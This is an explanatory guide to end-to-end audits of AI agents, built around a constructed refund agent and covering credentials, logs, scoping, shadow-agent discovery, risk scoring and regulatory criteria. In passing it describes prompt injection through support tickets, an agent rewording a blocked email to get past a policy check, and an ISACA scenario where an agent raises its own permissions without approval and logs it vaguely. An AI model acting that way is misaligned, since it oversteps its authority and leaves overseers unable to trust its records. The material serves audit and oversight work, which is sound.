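# Auditing an AI agent end to end: credentials, inputs, outputs, logs and incident response

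## What an end-to-end audit of an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model together with the software and tools that let it act on other systems to complete a task. An end-to-end audit is a single review of one agent as an organisation actually runs it. It covers the agent's credentials (what authority it holds), inputs (what reaches it), outputs (what it does), logs (whether its records can be trusted) and incident response (whether the organisation can stop the agent and explain what happened).

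Computer system auditors are already familiar with credentials, inputs, outputs, logs and incident response. Auditing an agent is different because the model chooses each action as it runs instead of following a fixed sequence. It bases those choices on text that may include material written by strangers, and its actions can include paying out money or deleting files.

### One run, from request to log entry

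A retailer's refund agent, constructed here as an example, reads support tickets, looks up orders, pays refunds and emails customers. Auditors are examining its work for September 2026. A single run goes roughly as follows.

1. A customer opens a ticket: the kettle arrived cracked, please refund it. This is the request.
2. The harness, which is the software that runs the model and calls tools on its behalf, assembles the context: the retailer's standing instructions, the ticket and a list of tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query.
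3. The model replies with text. It may first ask for the order lookup and then, once the harness has added the result to the context, for a refund on that order. No money has moved yet.
4. The harness calls the refund tool and presents a credential, meaning a key, token or certificate with which the agent proves its identity to another system. The payment system checks that the credential carries the right permission, a permission being one thing that a credential allows.
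5. The payment system sends the money. This is the effect, and reversing it takes a second transaction.
6. The harness writes an entry in the agent log, its own record of the run. The payment system separately enters the payment in its ledger.

Inputs come in at steps 1 and 2. The main danger there is prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly follows text in its input as an instruction, such as a ticket telling it to refund every order on the account. Credentials matter at step 4. Outputs cover the model's reply and the effect, along with any required human approval between the two. Logs are step 6. Incident response, which isn't tied to one step, is the organisation's ability to interrupt the run at any point, by halting the harness or revoking the credential, and to work out later what the agent did.

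The payment ledger in step 6 is an independent record because neither the agent nor its harness controls the system that wrote it. Auditors reconcile the agent log with such a record in both directions to find payments missing from the log and log entries with no matching payment.

What an auditor can learn from a log entry depends on its fields. For a task that one agent hands to another, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the calling agent's identity, the task description, the authorization token, the time and the outcome. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the instruction that connects the action to a purpose a person approved, the tool's inputs and outputs, the decision of any policy check, and the delegation chain at the time of the call. This chain is the sequence from the person who made the request, through agents and tools, to the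 system that acted. Sometimes an auditor can also consult a grant, a recorded permission from an authorization server, which may name the exact action and its approver. *Authorization Architectures* also recommends linking each step to the earlier steps it relied on, but warns that these links take the most resources to record and query at scale.

### Audit, criterion, control, evidence, finding

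The standard vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. Criteria are the requirements used for that judgement, whether they come from a law, a contract or the organisation's own policy. Evidence is any verifiable information relevant to the criteria, including records and statements of fact. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria.

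A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure, such as an approval step or a spending limit. The definition of *audit* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms includes a review of whether system controls are adequate. Auditors ask whether a control would work if people followed it (its design) and whether it worked throughout the audit period (its operation).

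Suppose the example retailer requires a manager to approve large refunds. That rule is the criterion, and the approval screen is the control. The approval records and the payment ledger are evidence. A finding would be that some large refunds in September went out without approval.

Three other activities resemble an audit and often supply it with evidence. A benchmark evaluation scores an agent on a prepared set of tasks. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) quotes a NIST draft's warning that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". In the paper's view, a score cannot establish that the same performance will carry over to a new deployment. An agent with an excellent score may also have a production key that permits far more than its job requires.

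NIST's *penetration testing* entry defines a penetration test as one in which assessors try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features, typically within agreed constraints. The attack is authorized. If it succeeds, it proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack doesn't show whether managers actually approved the refunds that required their approval in day-to-day operation.

Live monitoring is the practice most similar to an end-to-end audit, since it watches the same events as they occur and can raise an alarm or block a call. But it is meant to help the operator while the agent is running, and its records may be useful to the operator but lack information an auditor needs later. For example, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a dashboard that records prompts and tool names but not approvals, data categories or the caller's identity, and that has no protection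 against editing.

### From auditing models to auditing agents

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) dates AI auditing as a field to 2014, when Christian Sandvig and colleagues published *Auditing Algorithms*. In much of the early work, outsiders queried a finished product and measured its outputs, for example error rates in face analysis for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. These outsiders usually arrived after launch and could not see training data or internal decisions.

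*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed that companies audit their own AI systems before launch. Borrowing from aerospace, medical devices and finance, it set out five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents, which together form the basis of the audit report. One of its examples is a hypothetical photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit finds that older people are underrepresented in the face dataset, and the company can then retrain the model or leave the feature off by default. Raji and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in this approach: internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit.

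Mökander and colleagues addressed a different problem. One company trains a large language model and many others build on it, so no single audit covers everything. They proposed governance audits of the provider, model audits before release and application audits of each product, with the results of each used in the others. They argued that the three provide real assurance only when coordinated. They also wanted outside auditors and some continuous checking after deployment.

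Both schemes examine organisations, development work and models, but offer little help with the runs that an auditor of agents mostly handles, in which software calls tools, retries, asks for approval and changes something in the world. Nian and colleagues make this criticism and add that neither scheme addresses whether the evidence is safe from alteration.

### What makes an agent auditable

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people tend to use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and means that somebody can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened from the evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.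 Their central claim is that an agent system cannot be accountable without being auditable. Auditability does not guarantee accountability, however, since a company may keep flawless records and never review them.

They derive the conditions for auditability from the form of a defensible verdict, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action, c its context, ν the judgement "comply" or "violate", r the responsible party or chain of parties, and σ the guarantee that protects the record. Each element needs its own kind of evidence, which yields five dimensions of auditability.

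| Dimension | The auditor's question | One metric |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of the run's phases that the record shows |
| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the agent complied? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of machine-checkable policies that the record can decide |
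| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of policy-relevant actions with a full responsibility chain |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Integrity strength: a scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (digital signatures) |

An action counts as covered if even one field about it survives, so a log that holds only "refund tool called" for every refund would reach a coverage rate of 1. Nian and colleagues therefore pair the rate with record fidelity, the share of necessary fields that survive. The coverage rate's denominator, the number of relevant actions that really took place, is harder to establish. An agent log can't be used to count them because the count would leave out any action missing from the log, so an auditor needs an independent record to estimate the rate.

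Policy checkability allows three outcomes: compliance, violation and undecidable. If a rule requires prior approval but no entry in the record has a field for the approver, the record cannot show whether the agent complied, however many entries it holds. The decidability rate measures only whether the record can decide the policies, so a record proving that the agent broke every policy scores 1.

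Level 1 of the integrity scale is an append-only log, from which nobody can delete entries. Level 2 is a hash chain, a log in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so that later edits show. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it. Even level 3 protects only what the harness wrote down. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires testing the log's completeness against a record that the agent does not write.

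Nian and colleagues use one case to show that a record can satisfy some of the dimensions and fail others. A company's agent queries customer records and sends an email for a human operator. A day later, the recipient complains that the email disclosed confidential information. The record shows the query and the email, but not that the agent had first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, that the agent retried with changed wording, or that a person approved the second attempt.

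Suppose this record has no other defects. It contains every field of the query and the sent email, traces both to the operator, is signed, and has enough information to check compliance with the company's only written policy, which bans emailing data marked as payment details. If the company counts only queries and sent messages as relevant actions, the record fully satisfies four dimensions. Lifecycle coverage still fails because the record shows only two of the five phases (query, blocked attempt, rewrite, approval and sending), a coverage of 0.4. The auditor therefore cannot tell whether the agent was never blocked or reworded a blocked attempt to get past a control.

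The separation depends on how the company drew up its lists, though. Nian and colleagues count approvals among the policy-relevant actions, so by their count the missing approval also lowers action coverage. If a policy requires approval for such emails, the record is also no longer enough to determine whether every policy was followed. Because one gap will often lower several dimensions at once, the five work better as questions to ask about a record than as separate scores to add up.

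There is some evidence that a system can have this property with little added delay. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, which intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call while writing signed, hash-chained records. It directly supported every dimension except responsibility attribution, where it recorded the immediate executor and the session but not the full delegation chain behind them. The research group that reported these results also built Aegis, and 48 attacks is a small test set.

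### One review or several

A combined review can find faults that separate reviews miss. Suppose an agent and an unrelated billing program share one credential. A permissions review finds that the credential allows only what the two programs need. A log review finds an entry for every payment, each with a valid credential. An incident review finds a tested procedure for revoking the credential. The agent passes all three reviews, but the payment system's log entries cannot show which program paid, and staff will hesitate to revoke the credential because that would also stop billing. This is why *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for identities that distinguish individual agent instances, and why *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) ties log entries to a unique identity for each agent, with a named human owner and a procedure for tracing an incident back to that identity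 and owner. ISO has long used the term "combined audit" for the general practice of auditing two or more management systems together at one organisation.

An organisation may fairly object that its access reviews, log reviews and incident drills already cover the parts, and that a special audit for agents duplicates them. Six national cyber security agencies lean towards this view in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. They strongly recommend fitting agent risks into the organisation's existing security model. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* interprets this to mean that the agencies do not want agent security to become a separate discipline.

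That advice is sound about who should own the work and which methods they should reuse. It is less useful for a case like the one Nirupam Samanta imagines in an article for ISACA, an association of IT auditors. An agent tuning a system's performance raises its own permissions for half an hour, with no ticket or human approval, and the log entry reads "Permission temporarily elevated to complete task." Someone reviewing access at the end of the quarter would find the permissions back to normal, and someone reviewing the logs would find the expected entry. Somebody has to examine the log entry, the permission change and the missing approval together, which an existing team can do if its remit covers all three.

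Nobody knows how much more a combined review finds in practice. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not assessed any deployed system on all five dimensions and reached a verdict, so the argument for a combined review rests on cases like these, not on a measured comparison.

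## Setting the scope: which agent, which parts, which period and who audits

The scope of an audit is the written agreement about what the auditors will examine, over which dates and with what access. Setting the scope for an AI agent takes eight steps: find the organisation's agents, rank them by risk, choose one, draw a boundary around its parts, freeze its version, set the period, agree on access and name the auditor. The early steps are worth doing even though a manager usually has an agent in mind already. That agent is likely to be one the organisation knows well, and a riskier one may be running on a developer's laptop.

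### Finding the agents

Asking each department for a list of its agents may miss some of them. Governments have tried this with AI systems in general, and the lists were incomplete. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. One reason, reported in ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026), is that for part of that time its officials believed they had no AI uses to report.

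Published lists are even shorter. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems at 70 Dutch government organisations, and only 5% of those systems appeared in the public register. The rules did not require every system to be registered, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* points out, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. The US tax agency's own inventory listed 126 active AI uses, 65 of which GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes as too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. An auditor should ask for the internal list and then check it against records kept for other purposes.

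| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity directory | Registered agents, often with an owner and sign-in history | Agents that use an employee's login or a shared account |
| Cloud accounts | Running programs, service accounts, stored keys | Agents on laptops; programs that vanish between checks |
| Model bills | Keys and projects that pay for model use | Personal accounts, local models, agents bundled into other software |
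| Network traffic | Connections to known model services | The program behind a connection; laptops off the network; local models |
| Scans of laptops and servers | Installed products, configuration files, running programs | Agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud |

How much a directory reveals depends on licences and settings. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that gives each managed agent an identity with owners and sign-in logs. The system covers agents built with several Microsoft tools and some coding agents on local machines. It leaves out Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose activity goes to a separate audit service, and some features need an extra licence. An agent that a developer wrote with other tools and runs under a shared account might not appear. Cloud accounts may also disappear before inventory tools record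 them, as in one of the hypothetical scenarios in the ISACA article, where an agent starts hundreds of small programs, each with its own identity.

Home-made agents are the hardest to find, because an employee can write one in a few dozen lines of code, with no installer and no product name. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, compared the traces that two agents left on a Windows workstation. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left six kinds, including an install path, configuration folders and a work history. A short Python script that imitated an agent left only a connection to a model provider and a command shell it had started. A software inventory would show the script only as Python.

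Agent-like behaviour alone doesn't reliably identify an agent, because ordinary software also keeps connections open and runs commands. Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, five times each. The harmless workloads included "behavioural twins", which did exactly what an agent did but contacted an ordinary web service instead of a model. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin. The researchers' detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known model provider, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of its runs.

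However, the detector found an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. If successive scans were independent, eight of them would still miss such an agent about 4% of the time (two-thirds to the eighth power), so auditors should collect scans over days or weeks. The tests used one workstation, and the detector cannot detect agents inside virtual machines.

Auditors then match the lists against each other. A bill may identify an API key, the cloud account may show which program holds that key, and the directory may show who owns the program's identity. If auditors can't find an owner, they list the program as a possible unknown agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry, regularly reconciling it against the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key outside it. Auditors have to look both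 for running agents missing from the registry and for entries with no running agent, which may belong to retired agents whose credentials still work.

### What surveys say about unknown agents and incidents

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 for *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). It found that 82% of organisations had discovered "shadow" AI agents in the past year, although 68% reported high confidence in their visibility. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents.

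The survey answers don't establish the stronger claim in the headline of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2026), that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". The 82% would include an organisation that found an unlisted agent last spring and registered it the next day, but not one that never looked. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

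Of the same respondents, 51% said unlisted agents turned up in internal automation or scripting environments, 47% in AI model platforms, 40% in business software with built-in automation, and 40% in workflows made by developers. These locations are more useful for scoping than the headline figure. For example, an agent built into a subscription product may never appear on a bill for model usage.

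In the January survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one "AI agent-related" incident in the past 12 months. In an earlier survey of 445 professionals, which the Alliance ran in September and November 2025, 47% reported a "security incident involving an AI agent". The surveys had different respondents and wording, so the figures don't show a rise in incidents. Zenity, another vendor of agent security, paid for the earlier survey and helped write its questions.

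According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 54% of organisations in the earlier survey had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, a range too wide to be informative about any one company. Only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The release also reports that 53% had seen agents exceed their intended permissions and only 8% said this never happens, but it doesn't include the remaining respondents' answers.

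A third Alliance survey, of 228 professionals in January 2026, found task-automation agents in use at 67% of organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*. Aembit sponsored the survey, as reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent From Human*. All three sponsors have a commercial interest in alarming numbers. Even if the true rates are much lower, checking for unlisted agents takes little effort compared with auditing the wrong one.

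### Ranking the agents and choosing one

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, treats risk as a combination of how severe a failure would be and how likely it is. The sensitivity of the data, the range of the agent's actions and how reversible they are affect severity. The agent's autonomy affects likelihood, and its access to outside systems affects both. The framework gives no formula, but its factors are enough for a simple scoring rule.

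| Factor | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Only reads, or works in an isolated test area | Changes internal systems | Acts outside the organisation |
| Reversibility | Easy to undo | Costly to undo | Impossible to undo in some cases |
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | A person approves some actions | Nobody approves actions |
| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or ordinary customer data | Health, payment card or similar data |

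Auditors add the four scores, but any agent that scores 3 on both reach and reversibility goes to the top of the list regardless of its total. Without that exception, an agent that sends irrevocable payments, with a person approving each one, could score 9 and rank below an unsupervised agent that edits internal health records, which could score 10.

The hypothetical refund agent from the previous section pays refunds of up to €200 automatically, and a person must approve larger ones. It scores 3 for reach and 3 for reversibility because it emails customers, and nobody can reliably recall an email. It also scores 2 for autonomy and 2 for customer data, for a total of 10. An agent that summarises internal meetings might score 1 for reach, 1 for reversibility, 3 for autonomy and 2 for data, for a total of 7.

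The score should reflect the riskiest action the agent's permissions allow, not its usual work. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of request its IT support agent might receive. The agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, by itself. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. An average over all tickets would make this agent look harmless even if its credential permitted security changes.

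The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that government organisations had an incentive to classify their own systems as low risk, so auditors should get the facts from the agent's owner but assign the points themselves. If two agents tie, the one run by an outside provider can go first, since IMDA counts limited visibility into a provider's operations as a further risk. An agent shouldn't drop down the list because its records are poor, since that would reward the teams that keep the worst logs.

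### Drawing the boundary and freezing the version

The audit's boundary separates what the auditors will test from what they will accept without testing. It has to include the agent's tools as well as the model, because the same model can be harmless with one set of tools and dangerous with another. IMDA's list of an agent's components also includes its controls and logging, which are easy to forget because separate teams often run them.

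| Part | What to record | What auditors lose if a provider won't open it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version, settings | Whether the model or its filters changed under the same name |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Full text and every edit | Instructions that a vendor added |
| Harness | Software version, retry and stopping rules | Calls that it blocked, changed or repeated |
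| Tools | Definitions, versions, the system each one reaches | What a tool did after it received the call |
| Memory | What the agent stores between runs, and who can write to it | Whether old or planted text influenced a run |
| Sub-agents | Every agent that it can start or hand work to | Which agent acted, and on whose authority |
| Controls and logs | Approval steps, limits, alerts, storage of records | Whether a control ran, and whether anyone edited the record |

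Outside providers can appear in any of these rows. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to a support-ticket agent without properly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on authorization decisions it stored at start-up. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

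If the auditors had limited the scope to the ticket agent, they might have found that every call carried a valid authorization. To find out when the attack began, they would need the supplier's records. If the supplier refuses to share them, the auditors can still test what the component can do and compare its calls with records on the systems it reached. They can also ask for an independent assurance report on the supplier that covers the right service and dates. They record anything they still cannot examine as a limitation in the scope statement.

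The other party may be a customer rather than a supplier. A customer's own AI assistant may write the support ticket, and the retailer has no right to inspect that assistant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes deployments in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Auditors can follow a case from agent to agent in the first arrangement. Under shared rules, they may have access to a partner's records if the rules provide for it. In an open environment, they can examine only the messages that arrive, so the audit covers the customer's ticket but not the assistant that wrote it.

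Freezing the version means keeping a copy of everything that determines how the agent behaves, so that later tests use the same agent that did the work. The auditors save the system prompt, tool definitions and harness code, and they calculate a hash of each file so they can detect later changes. They usually can't copy a model that a provider hosts, but they should at least record its exact version, because some model names always point to the newest release.

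Even when the provider gives a model's exact name, the auditor is relying on the provider's word that this is the model in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes standards for audits of leading AI developers, recommends that auditors develop statistical signatures to show whether the model they audited is the one in use. In a simple version, the auditor would ask the model the same questions many times at the start of the audit and again at the end, then compare the spread of answers. A matching spread makes a change of model less likely but doesn't rule it out.

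The business can keep improving its agent during the freeze. If somebody edits the system prompt halfway through the period, the auditors keep both versions and analyse the runs under each separately. Otherwise they may test the new prompt and wrongly conclude that the old one behaved the same way.

### A single date or a period

A test on a single date can show whether a control exists and is well designed, but auditors need to examine a longer period to find out whether it kept working. Suppose somebody at the retailer raised the automatic refund limit from €200 to €500 for a weekend and then restored it. A test on the last day of the month would find the correct limit, whereas a review of the whole month's refunds would show the payments made under the wrong one. In SOC 2, an American scheme for auditing service companies, a Type 1 report covers controls on a single date and a Type 2 report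 covers their operation over a period.

Auditing an agent as of a single date is quicker than auditing it over a period, and it may be the only option for an agent that went live last week. Auditing over a period requires records kept from the start of that period, because missing logs can't be created afterwards. The period also has to be long enough for the control to have been used enough times for failures to show up. If an approval step fails on average once in every 100 uses, a period with 30 uses has about a 26% chance of containing a failure, compared with 95% for a period with 300.

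### Access, independence and effort

Auditors with the most access are often the least independent, and choosing between them means deciding which shortage does less damage.

| Auditor | Independence | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Works for the audited organisation; stronger if it reports to the board | Usually the widest, including staff and live systems |
| Paid external auditor | Separate organisation, but the audited one usually chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract grants |
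| Customer | Has its own reasons to look for faults | Often only documents, answers to questions and its own data |
| Regulator | Doesn't depend on the organisation's consent or repeat business | Can be compulsory, within its legal powers |

*Frontier AI Auditing* links the confidence an audit can provide to the auditors' independence and access. At the lowest of its four levels, a small team works for a few weeks or months, largely through ordinary access to the model, and relies heavily on the company's statements. The team can find glaring problems, but not deliberate concealment or gaps between the company's documents and what its staff do. The independence conditions are fairly light, such as disclosing conflicts of interest.

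At the next level, the auditors work for months and draw mainly on direct evidence. They sample logs, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests. They can catch carelessness in the areas they examine but may miss problems elsewhere. To be independent at this level, auditors must also wait between working for the company and auditing it, and earn income from enough other clients. The audited company can still pay for the audit, which is not allowed at the third level.

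The paper's cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, are about $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the two highest. These figures are for audits of frontier model developers, which include tests for dangerous capabilities and examine much of the organisation. An audit of one refund agent should cost far less. The effort required will depend mostly on how many systems hold the agent's records and how easily the auditors can extract those records.

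The distinction between statements and direct evidence also applies to small audits. Internal auditors who accept screenshots from the agent's developers are relying on the developers' word, even if their formal access is wide. The access agreement should let auditors extract records themselves through read-only accounts. It should also name the staff they may interview and provide a separate copy of the agent for testing attacks that might cause harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that the audited company should not be able to observe or influence the tests, since it could otherwise prepare for them. The agreement should also require auditors to report urgent problems the day they find them, such as the agent paying out money wrongly.

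For a first audit of an internal agent, an internal team is often the practical choice, provided that none of its members built or ran the agent. The team still shares an employer with the people who built and run it, the weakness that Raji and colleagues acknowledged. An organisation can reduce this weakness by having an outsider repeat a sample of the work. If customers or a court will rely on the result, an external auditor is worth the extra cost and the slower negotiations over access.

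### The refund agent's scope statement

The constructed retailer gives the job to its internal audit team, and the two sides sign the following statement.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Agent | The refund agent, which reads support tickets, looks up orders, pays refunds and emails customers |
| Refund rule | The agent may pay refunds of up to €200 automatically; a person must approve larger ones |
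| Period | 1 to 30 September 2026, by the time of payment for refunds |
| Inside the boundary | Model version and settings, system prompt, harness, tools, memory, any sub-agents, credentials, approval step, agent log, alerts and the procedure for stopping the agent |
| Records from other systems | Support tickets, orders, approvals, the payment ledger and sent emails |
| Version | The configuration in use on 1 September and every change up to 30 September |
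| Excluded | How the provider trained and runs the model; the payment system's internal workings; the retailer's other agents; refunds that staff pay without the agent; whether the refund policy is fair or generous |
| Access | Read-only accounts, with the auditors extracting the records themselves; attacks only on a separate test copy |
| Auditor | Internal audit, reporting to the board; no member built or operates the agent |

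The audit excludes refunds paid by staff rather than by the agent, but the auditors still need every refund in the payment ledger. If the retailer removed the staff refunds before handing over the data, it might also remove agent refunds that somebody had mislabelled, and the auditors couldn't tell.

The auditors also need ledger entries from the first days of October. If the agent requests a refund late on 30 September, the payment system might not pay it until 1 October. The payment would then fall outside the audit period, but the request would still appear in September's agent log. Without the October entries, the auditors couldn't tell a late payment from a missing one.

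## Choosing the criteria and writing claims that records can settle

Auditors should choose their criteria before they open any records, so that they can't pick whichever rule the evidence satisfies. The refund agent's scope statement supplies one criterion, that a person must approve refunds above €200. Laws, standards and security guidance can supply more, but some of them set requirements for the organisation rather than the agent, and much of their wording is too vague to test without rewriting.

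### Laws, standards and guidance

| Document | Version or date | What it examines | Who can certify compliance | Does it test a particular agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 law, amended July 2026 | AI systems, with duties that depend on their risk | The provider itself or, for some high-risk systems, an outside "notified body" | Yes, if the agent is high-risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | How an organisation governs its AI | Accredited certification bodies | No |
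| SOC 2 | Each report states its own date or period | A service company's controls over customer data | Nobody; an independent auditor issues a report | Only as part of the service that the report covers |
| AIUC-1 | Release of 15 July 2026 | The controls and test results of a named agent | The company that owns the standard, after an outside audit | Yes |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 | December 2025 | Ten security risks of agents | Nobody | No, but auditors can use it as a checklist |
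| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | 1 May 2026 | Practices for building and running agents securely | Nobody | No, but auditors can turn its recommendations into criteria |

The AI Act is the only law among the six, although a contract can require a company to follow any of the others. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for AI systems cover agents, and that an agent must meet the additional requirements for high-risk systems only if it is classified as high-risk.

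The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing an agent's model or giving it new tools may well count as a significant change, so auditors will need a dated version history to tell whether the exemption still holds.

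The high-risk uses in Annex III include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose and treat a complex agentic system as a whole. Paying refunds for cracked kettles is not a listed use, so the refund agent is probably not high-risk. It could become high-risk if it also judged customers' creditworthiness, probably even if a sub-agent did the credit check.

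The Act's transparency rules, by contrast, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They cover agents that interact with people, so auditors could check whether customers who received the refund agent's emails in September knew they were dealing with an AI system.

Even a high-risk agent may never need an outside certificate. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require a check by a notified body, and providers of the rest assess their own systems. The 2026 regulation includes "Agentic AI" in the list of codes that notified bodies use to state their expertise, but the code does not create a duty to have an agent certified.

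A supplier is more likely to offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. A certified company may have a sound procedure for assigning permissions and still run an agent whose credential allows too much. A SOC 2 Type 2 report is better evidence of daily work because it covers a period, but the controls it tests might concern staff access to customer data rather than refunds.

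ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 cover an AI agent through the organisation, while Fini, which sells customer-service agents, describes AIUC-1 as the scheme that certifies the agent itself. Fini also says the AI Act covers agents through the organisation, but this is too simple because the Act's high-risk requirements apply to a particular system.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a private American firm, develops AIUC-1. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the international Financial Stability Board in July 2026, describes how certification works. Accredited outside auditors assess the agent's controls, while AIUC runs recurring technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. The British standards body BSI offers the controls audit, as its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes, and so does the audit firm Schellman. Schellman's Sigman (2026) says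 in *What is AIUC-1?* that the process usually takes four to eight weeks and that AIUC's staff first help the customer find and fix gaps. AIUC therefore helps prepare the agent, tests it and decides whether it passes. It discloses its commercial interest and says that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement, but a careful buyer would still ask to see the outside auditor's findings.

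AIUC's response includes a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. As evidence, AIUC proposes tool restrictions, transaction limits, records of tool calls and a test that attempts actions beyond the agent's authority. Human approval is only a supplemental control that the customer may select, so on that description an agent could earn the certificate without anyone checking a rule like the retailer's. For logging, typical evidence includes screenshots of the configuration or example entries, according to a copy of the standard at myctrl.tools. These can show that a log exists but not that it contains every refund.

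The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes lists of common weaknesses in software. Its agentic Top 10 is most useful for finding questions that the company's own policy leaves out. For example, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites entry ASI02 for its advice to log an action's arguments, which are the values the agent passes to a tool, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a refund.

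CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced *Careful adoption* with the five other agencies that wrote it. The document's recommendations vary widely in how easily an auditor can test them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to maintain "comprehensive logs", but "comprehensive" has no fixed meaning. They also advise isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, which an auditor can check by examining permissions. Another recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A retailer that adopted the whole document as its criteria might fail on that point before an auditor examined any refunds, so it makes more sense to adopt specific recommendations.

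Auditors can start with the law and any contractual promises, then add the organisation's own policies, and finally use guidance to judge whether those policies are good enough. Without the last step, a company could pass by writing a lax policy and following it. Suppose the retailer's policy let the agent decide which refunds counted as large. The agent might follow that policy perfectly, but the auditors could still report the policy as weak, because the agencies recommend that designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval.

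### What makes a claim checkable

Companies usually describe their agents in sentences such as "our agent is safe" or "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, which Yue Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, sets out how to turn such a sentence into something an auditor can check. Before anyone reaches a verdict, the claim has to specify four things:

- the policy, including its version
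- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which auditors must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- a decision rule that connects the evidence to a verdict

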